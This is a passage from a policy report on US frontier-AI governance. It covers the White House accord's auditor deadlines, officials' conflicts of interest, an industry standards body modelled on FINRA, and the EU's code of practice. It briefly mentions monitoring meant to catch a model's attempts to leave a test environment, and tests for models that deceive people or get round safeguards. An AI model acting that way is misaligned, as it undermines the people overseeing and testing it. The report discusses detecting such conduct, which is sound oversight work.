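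The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its commitments, which nobody could do in September. Semafor said the meeting added "heft" to the agreement but still described it as nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). At least in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, only the commitment on board review is softened by the word "aim".

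Oddly, however, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have the standards that an auditor would check. Early hiring would let auditors point out gaps while a company is still writing its standards. But auditors who help to design a control are poorly placed to judge it, which is why American law forbids accounting firms from designing the financial systems of companies they audit.

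Each company is also audited against its own standards. If one company required its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to leave a test environment and another required 95%, both could pass. A common minimum would prevent this, and might come from the companies' regular meetings or from the standards body that some of them are planning.

Under the deadlines, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. The September text accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company that already works with an outside evaluator may have little new to do. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Of the five commitments, a company has to announce only the roadmap, so it could meet every deadline without publishing the auditor's findings or the board committee's conclusions.

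The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date. The task force and Trump could criticise the company publicly. As with the state attorneys general's voluntary safeguards, a company that falsely advertised its compliance could be sued for deceiving consumers, in this case by the FTC. Ferguson, who would decide whether to sue, attended the December meeting. A company that openly admitted it was late would be at little risk of such a suit.

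### The interests of Ferguson, Kupor and Sacks

Ferguson's conflict comes from his two jobs and involves no known private stake. Weeks before the accord, the FTC opened an investigation into AI's potential harms to consumers, and the investigation covers several of the signatories. Ferguson attended the signing and revealed the investigation the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force. Austin objects that Ferguson now helps manage the government's relationship with companies he is investigating.

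One argument for including him is that an official with legal powers is the nearest thing the task force has to a government backstop, and companies may take its requests more seriously because of him. The danger is that the investigation becomes a bargaining tool, and a company's treatment depends on whether it pleases the White House rather than whether it harmed anyone. Consumer-protection agencies do not usually concern themselves with winning the AI race, but one FTC official told the New York Post that America needed to win it "absolutely".

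Kupor has a possible conflict of interest because he was the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and later its managing partner. The firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and SpaceX. It has also funded the political group that Brockman and his wife support, which opposes state AI laws.

Senate-confirmed officials, including Kupor, who was confirmed in July 2025, must publicly disclose their financial interests and sign an ethics agreement stating what they will sell and which matters they will avoid. Federal ethics rules are much less strict about a former job than about a current financial stake. For one year, an official should normally stay out of specific matters in which a former employer is a party. Kupor's year ended before the task force was created, and the rule would not have covered every company in which his former firm held shares.

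A current stake matters far more than Kupor's former job title because it falls under the criminal conflict-of-interest law described in connection with Schmidt. Venture capital partners often keep a right to part of a fund's profits for years after they leave the firm. If Kupor kept such a right in a fund that owns OpenAI or SpaceX shares, he would need to step aside from matters that affect those companies or obtain a waiver.

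The law also applies more readily here than it did to the NSCAI's broad advice on spending. A decision about whether one company responded properly to an incident is clearly a "particular matter". A standard aimed at a handful of frontier developers very likely is too, because the ethics rules define the term to include matters that focus on a small, identifiable group.

Sacks has been the best-known recipient of a waiver in AI policy, though he is not one of the task force's leaders. He became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 as a special government employee and stayed at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him two waivers that year, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Under the legal test for an adviser like Sacks, the official who appointed him, or a delegate, judges whether the remaining interest is too small to be likely to affect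 the integrity of his work. Reviewers may consider the stake as a share of the adviser's wealth as well as its dollar value, so a very rich adviser can keep a stake that would disqualify someone less wealthy.

In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Critics said his policies could make these investments more valuable. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money, because he had sold stakes in leading AI companies. The count shows how widely his interests were spread but not how large they were. Many of the stakes may have been tiny, and almost any software company now has some tie to AI. The public filings did not give the value of his remaining investments, so outsiders could not check whether the waiver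 was justified.

These interests bear on the risk report that the task force commissioned. Trump's order of January 2025 made Sacks and Kratsios co-chairs of the council that will write it. In March 2026 Trump appointed technology executives to the council, including Zuckerberg, Huang and Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Kupor's old firm. The two executives who did most to bring about the accord can therefore help to write the government's assessment of "model control and accountability", which is also the subject of the accord. Unlike the task force, the council is an advisory committee under the 1972 act, so the public has a right to follow at least some of this work.

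### Industry leadership and the missing public

The administration says it wants the industry to lead. At the September launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The reasoning is that the companies understand their models best, and that heavy regulation could slow American developers in their race with China or help large firms shut out small ones.

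Speed is the best argument for this approach. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed agreement in about a week, and an act of Congress would have taken far longer. The agreement also brought together companies that disagree sharply about safety. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, signed it, as did Huang. Officials can learn from the voluntary version before they make anything compulsory.

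Austin replies that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Such polls are decent evidence that the public wants more than self-policing, but poor evidence about details. A supporter of the accord could say that outside auditors are what the 86% asked for, although the accord's standards are the companies' own rather than independent.

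The public has some representation, because Trump is elected and the task force's leaders answer to him. Voters can punish his party if AI causes a disaster. This accountability is real but very coarse, and it works badly when voters cannot see what officials asked for or what the companies refused.

The absence of other groups has already affected what the accord covers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, supports industry-led safety but predicts that companies left to themselves would measure only whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical skills are, and whether people can control it. The accord's list of risks is close to this and does not mention children's safety or privacy, which were among the first concerns states raised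 at the attorneys general's task force.

Nguyen proposes that civil-society groups nominate a technology policy organisation to say which harms matter most to the public. Public-interest groups would also join the industry's standards body as advisers. If the companies rejected their advice, the groups could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the task force. The proposal is weaker than Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, because the groups could not sue and would not necessarily see everything the officials see. It does meet one of Ayres and Braithwaite's concerns, since the groups would choose their own representative.

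The task force could adopt much of this before its 120 days run out, without waiting for Congress. If it also gave a non-profit a permanent seat, it would no longer consist entirely of federal employees, and the 1972 act would probably require it to open its meetings to the public.

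## The plan for an industry-run standards body modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator

Under the White House accord, an auditor checks each company against standards the company wrote itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could write shared standards, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modelling it on FINRA, which polices American brokers under federal supervision. The three companies originally wanted federal supervision for the AI body too, but by September 2026 they were planning to start without it.

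### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the public in the United States has to join FINRA. It writes rules for these firms, inspects them, enforces its own rules and federal securities law, and registers the people who work for them (FINRA, 2026). The firms pay for this through fees. FINRA keeps the fines it collects separate from its operating budget and restricts their use, which reduces its incentive to fine firms for revenue.

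The firms finance FINRA but hold a minority of the seats on its board. Public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, have 12 seats, industry governors have 10, and the chief executive has one. According to FINRA, the board appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's candidates. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes how small and large firms vote separately for candidates from firms of their own size. If a governor's change of job upsets the required balance, the other governors can end that person's term.

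A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and finally to a federal court. FINRA's rules also need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can rewrite them. It rarely does, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), but the possibility gives FINRA a reason to write rules that the SEC will accept.

The SEC was less involved at first. Law scholar Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress extended the approach to brokers outside the exchanges, who formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress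 gave the SEC much more power to change the private bodies' rules, review their decisions and enforce the law directly.

### FINRA's record

The public majority on the board dates from a scandal. NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If dealers use only even eighths, the smallest gap between their buying and selling prices is 25 cents instead of 12.5, so an investor who buys and immediately sells 1,000 shares loses at least $250 instead of $125.

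In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce its rules properly, and that dealers had undue influence over it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the SEC required 14 reforms, including substantial independent representation in NASD's governance. Outside researchers and the SEC had to correct the self-regulator, which was too close to its members.

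FINRA now wants to undo part of that reform. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, which would give the public between 41.7% and 47.4% of the two groups' combined seats. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the scandal ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now decide whom to punish. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but a governor who works for a broker still has an interest in how strictly FINRA treats brokers.

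Some critics think even a public majority on the board is too weak a safeguard. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued that the industry had substantial control over FINRA when its board had 13 public governors and 10 from industry. These lawyers earn their living from claims against brokers, so they are not neutral either. Conservatives have made nearly the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an article the Examiner had published a year earlier, which called for FINRA's abolition and described such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

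The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database of brokers to study misconduct among American financial advisers. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and about a third of these were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those had a new job in the industry within a year. So FINRA leaves many known offenders in business, although the study doesn't show whether a government agency would remove more of them. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and no comparable database exists for AI developers.

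### The constitutional limit on private enforcement

Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a broker's business, so FINRA exercises something close to government power. American courts let private bodies help to regulate only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not strike down FINRA as a whole.

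An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection, with billions of dollars at stake. Frazier points out that fixing the constitutional problem could remove the reason for having a private body. The body may be unconstitutional if the government supervises it only loosely, but having the government review every important decision would cause the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

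Frazier examines the problem further in a 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts that the case for delegation is serious. Governments know less than the companies and move slowly, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by Washington. But Frazier warns that self-regulation has failed repeatedly in ways its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

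### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, Wall Street's self-regulator. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a month earlier. Thomas had already argued for such a body in April, and Google had adopted the idea in a policy paper in June.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly pay for. The process would have four steps:

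1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.

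The companies would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Smaller developers whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt.

Hassabis told Axios that independent members would form a majority of the board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other experts would sit beside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He did not mention consumer or civil-rights groups, so the watchdog would oversee technical questions with no member specifically representing the public.

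The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had instead proposed a government agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

### The administration's draft and why it stalled

Within days of Hassabis's essay, news emerged that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped draft a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. The draft was meant to satisfy both banks worried about AI-enabled hacking and AI companies that wanted predictable rules. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or what exactly the SEC would do. Thomas notes that the SEC has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations but cannot judge whether a model could help someone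 build a biological weapon.

The plan then lost momentum. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Soon afterwards, Zuckerberg and Huang helped to bring about the voluntary White House accord, so two opponents of a regulator had a large part in shaping what the government did instead.

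### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would turn companies' voluntary promises into specific standards and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. It would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment.

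The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called, already did some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Two sets of tests might catch more problems, but they could also let a company emphasise whichever result it preferred.

The working group discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who sat on the Homeland Security board as President Biden's science adviser. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan had advised the White House on AI policy until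 that June, and before that he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Both jobs would give him relevant knowledge but also conflicts of interest.

The possible scientific advisers had conflicts of a different kind. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and would advise the body that decides who is qualified to evaluate them. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre, whose work the authority might duplicate. Both know the subject very well, and recusal could deal with much of the problem. However, the working group had reportedly not formally contacted everyone on its list, so these names show only what kind of leader the companies had in mind.

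Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a board or a chief executive.

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the companies' plan.

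| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Three founding companies; others undecided |
| Money | Fees from members | Mostly from industry | No public details |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry, chief executive | Independent majority | No public details |
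| Rules | Bind members once the SEC approves them | Tests become compulsory once they prove reliable | Common standards, with no legal force |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | A model that fails stays off the US market | No public details |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

The companies' plan follows FINRA in letting the industry write and update its own technical rules, but it lacks the three things that make brokers obey FINRA: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. An article in Lawfare had already identified these as what separates a self-regulatory organisation from a voluntary group. It explained that they were missing from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group to which every major American developer except xAI belonged.

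### Industry money and the credit-rating agencies

In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They consider how a FINRA for AI could avoid the same conflict of interest.

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on the rating, but the seller of the bond usually chooses the agency and pays for it. An agency that gives too many low ratings risks losing customers to a more generous competitor. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year. The pay arrangement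 was one cause, and the agencies' reliance on poor models of the housing market was another.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks. Brokers pay FINRA but cannot move to a more lenient regulator, and with more than 3,000 member firms, few could hurt it by withholding money. The AI authority would start with three members. If they paid equal shares, any one of them could cut the authority's income by a third by leaving, and nothing in the published plans would prevent that.

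The resemblance to credit ratings becomes much closer if companies choose their own auditors from the authority's approved list. Suppose, to invent an example, that five auditors each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others. A company that has to use one assigned auditor has a 10% chance of passing. If it can try all five and publish only the best result, its chance is

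1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Every auditor in this example is honest. The authority could prevent the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by making companies disclose every audit they commission.

Supporters of industry funding reply that good testing is expensive. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The levy would reduce any single developer's influence, but imposing it would require a law.

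*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* also argues that capture is a risk under every system. Technology companies already lobby in private, and a supervised body would at least move their influence into a formal process open to government and outsiders. This argument holds for a body that puts its rules out for public comment, but it gives little support to the companies' own plan, because outsiders have no formal role in the working group and know about its discussions mainly from leaks.

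### Whether the authority would be a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute was about who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). David Sacks had made a similar charge against Anthropic, one of the founders, in October 2025, well before the plan existed, when he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. In July 2026 he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

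Gomez and Sacks both have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the three companies, and Sacks kept many technology investments while advising the president. But the worry is reasonable, and Stigler had the same one about established firms using rules to keep out competitors. A month of expensive testing would be a small expense for Google but might seriously delay a start-up.

A voluntary authority cannot by itself keep a company's model off the market, but it could start to do so indirectly if government buyers, insurers or courts began to judge product safety by its standards. Thomas suggests the government could buy only from companies that meet approved standards, even before Congress acts. He says companies that join early would gain an advantage because the norms they set would probably last. He offers this as a reason to join, but it also supports Gomez's complaint.

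Several measures could limit the danger. Hassabis would exempt smaller models and give open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas would have all members elect the industry's governors, so that no company automatically has a seat. He would also let the government decide which firms the rules cover, because existing members would want to set the threshold to suit themselves. At first the rules would cover developers with a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. Under the companies' plan, the authority itself would decide which firms are covered.

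Antitrust law also gives rivals some protection. The three founders may agree on how to test for a danger, but an agreement to delay products or refuse to deal with a competitor could be illegal. Thomas wants Congress to create an exemption for cooperation on safety. He also suggests that the president could sponsor a temporary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors coordinate for national defence. Such an exemption would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but if no one supervised the group, it would also remove one of the few legal checks on it.

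### The missing government backstop

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that self-regulatory organisations could play a narrow part in AI regulation but says they can't replace public oversight. His *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings, that companies will need more than their own rules to make them act in the public interest.

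A broker that defies FINRA can lose the right to do business, and the SEC can act if FINRA won't. By contrast, if a member such as OpenAI released a model that had failed the authority's tests, the other two companies could expel it, but OpenAI would keep selling the model and would no longer have to fund the authority. Expulsion would do some harm to its reputation but, as with the White House accord, the main legal risk would come from falsely claiming to comply.

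A government backstop matters for writing rules as well as enforcing them. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular danger by a fixed date and impose its own if the response was inadequate, which would give the companies a reason to write a good rule themselves. No law requires the planned authority to write anything, so it would have even less reason to revise a rule that had become inconvenient.

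The best defence of a voluntary body is that it can start sooner and become compulsory later. Hassabis planned this sequence from the beginning, and Congress could then adopt standards that had already been tested. But legislators may feel less need to act once the body exists. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating new organisations, and that this does not necessarily solve the problem. Self-regulation has worked much better in the nuclear industry, where a government regulator backed it, than in the chemical industry, where at first nobody could punish a firm for ignoring the industry's code.

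An existing self-regulatory organisation, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, may also set safety rules for some AI companies. American stock exchanges write rules for the companies listed on them, and the SEC supervises those rules. In December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which is small, proposed standards that would require a yearly independent examination of a company's AI safeguards and public reporting on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The SEC would supervise these rules from the start, but a company that disliked them could list its shares on a different exchange.

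### Experts or a politically controlled agency

The case for a private body became stronger in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had made independent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that every new AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis prefers a board of independent experts to write standards, with auditors to check that companies follow them. The concern is practical, since the government's testing centre stopped publishing its research as the White House became more involved.

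Gadinis uses accounting as the model. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it operated as a club of those bodies. Then the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it reformed. From 2001 its board members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

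This is good evidence that private experts can write standards that governments trust. But the club reformed because a government agency refused to accept its work, and the AI authority would lack that kind of pressure. Accountants could also draw on centuries of bookkeeping, whereas Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, and a certificate may soon be out of date because developers keep changing their products.

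Thomas tries to combine expert independence with legal force. His board's members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A president could block a new member or a rule through the supervising agency, but could not dismiss a troublesome board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three.

The rule for appointing independent governors is less reassuring. Each new one would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let companies reject anyone they feared. Few of the stubborn activists Ayres and Braithwaite relied on would be appointed.

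### Separating functions by who pays

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the proposed body into three structurally and financially separate parts: one to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, one to build shared testing tools, and one to evaluate models. The part that writes the definitions could take no money from AI companies. Companies would instead pay for the tools, through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs industry benchmarks.

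This puts company money where it can do the least harm. Outsiders can fairly easily inspect a testing tool that several evaluators share, whereas a slightly weaker definition of "safe" could help every company that paid for it and be hard to notice. The separation is imperfect because a company that builds the tools also influences what is easy to measure. Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Taxpayers' money would come with political control, and some of the donors most interested in AI safety have investments in AI companies.

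The authors also raise a problem that FINRA never had. Evaluators who examine every leading model before release would hold secrets that foreign spies want. If the government classified all their findings, the public could not judge the evaluators' work, but publishing everything might help attackers. Allied governments might also be reluctant to trust an American body that the industry funds.

### Competing private regulators

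*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes another redesign, in which private regulators compete for AI companies' business. Governments would license the regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to stop a regulator from attracting customers by being lenient.

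Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system. A developer certified by a licensed body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. If the government revoked the body's licence, the companies it had certified would lose that protection, which would give companies a reason to avoid certifiers that seemed likely to lose their licences.

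In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813, a bill along these lines. The original version would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models could have used the certificate as a defence if sued for injury or property damage. This might draw companies in without forcing them, but it would also weaken the lawsuits that could expose a careless certifier.

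The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee that year. California instead passed its frontier AI law, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Gadinis wrote in September 2026 that California had just "registered the inspectors", but asked what standard they would inspect against.

In Frazier's version, each private body would cover one kind of danger and answer to one federal supervisor. A body that tested for hacking skills might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one that tested for biological dangers to the health department. The government's AI testing centre would set minimum standards for all of them, because developers might otherwise look for the most lenient evaluator. The private bodies could test models and recommend repairs, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision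 to block a release. Federal control over these decisions would reduce the constitutional problem in *Alpine*, but it would also give the final decision to officials whom the president can dismiss, which Gadinis wanted to avoid.

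## How the European Union wrote its code of practice with companies and civil society

The European Union passed a law before it wrote its code of practice, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their standards authority without one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that develop AI models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, universities and civil-society groups. The EU had tried once before to write AI principles with the industry, and one participant had called the outcome "ethics washing".

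### The expert group of 2018 to 2020

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Metzinger wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article published in April 2019 when the guidelines came out, that only four members were ethicists. The other 48 came from politics, universities, civil society and, above all, industry.

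Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Metzinger wrote that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines" as well.

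Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account to the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. The group also dropped a section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems.

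Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. The AI Act later banned social scoring, one of the proposed red lines, which counts partly against his charge. The Act does not cover military AI, so autonomous weapons remain outside it. The guidelines may have delayed regulation, but they did not prevent it. The group's influence was limited. When the Commission published its AI policy plans in February 2020, many members were disappointed that it had mostly ignored their detailed proposals, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

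Outsiders could not check the members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying that these contained personal data.

### The law behind the Code

The AI Act sets two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every company that provides such a model must document it and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

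The act says little about how to do this. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the Code as key to putting the act into effect. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

This division of labour was a political compromise. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, says that lawmakers weakened most of the binding duties for general-purpose models during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. A voluntary code was meant to supply the missing safeguards. As a fallback, lawmakers allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

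### The chairs and the consultants

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to chair four working groups and draft the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised Britain's taskforce. Companies could comment on the text but did not write it. This helped keep them from setting the agenda, a protection the White House accord lacked.

The Commission described the chairs as independent, but there seems to be no public account of how it checked this, what interests the 13 declared or whether anyone stepped aside from a topic. Britain published the terms it agreed with Ian Hogarth, so this kind of disclosure is possible.

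More is known about the consultants who helped the AI Office, the Commission unit that ran the process. They were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while the drafting was under way.
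- Accenture, which sells AI services with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. This gave the consultants less power than drafting the code would have, but whoever summarises hundreds of comments can influence which ones the chairs notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought the arrangement could be politically problematic even if it was legal.

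In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that EU rules oblige the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). No ruling appears to be public.

### Separate workshops for model providers

More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Only the companies that build the models also got their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half the invitation list.

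The other 350 or so organisations attended working groups and large plenary meetings online. They submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. The head of a writers' association never received a list of participants, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

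Civil-society groups had wanted their own workshop from early on. They got one after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant from Article 19, a free-expression group. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while others stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them.

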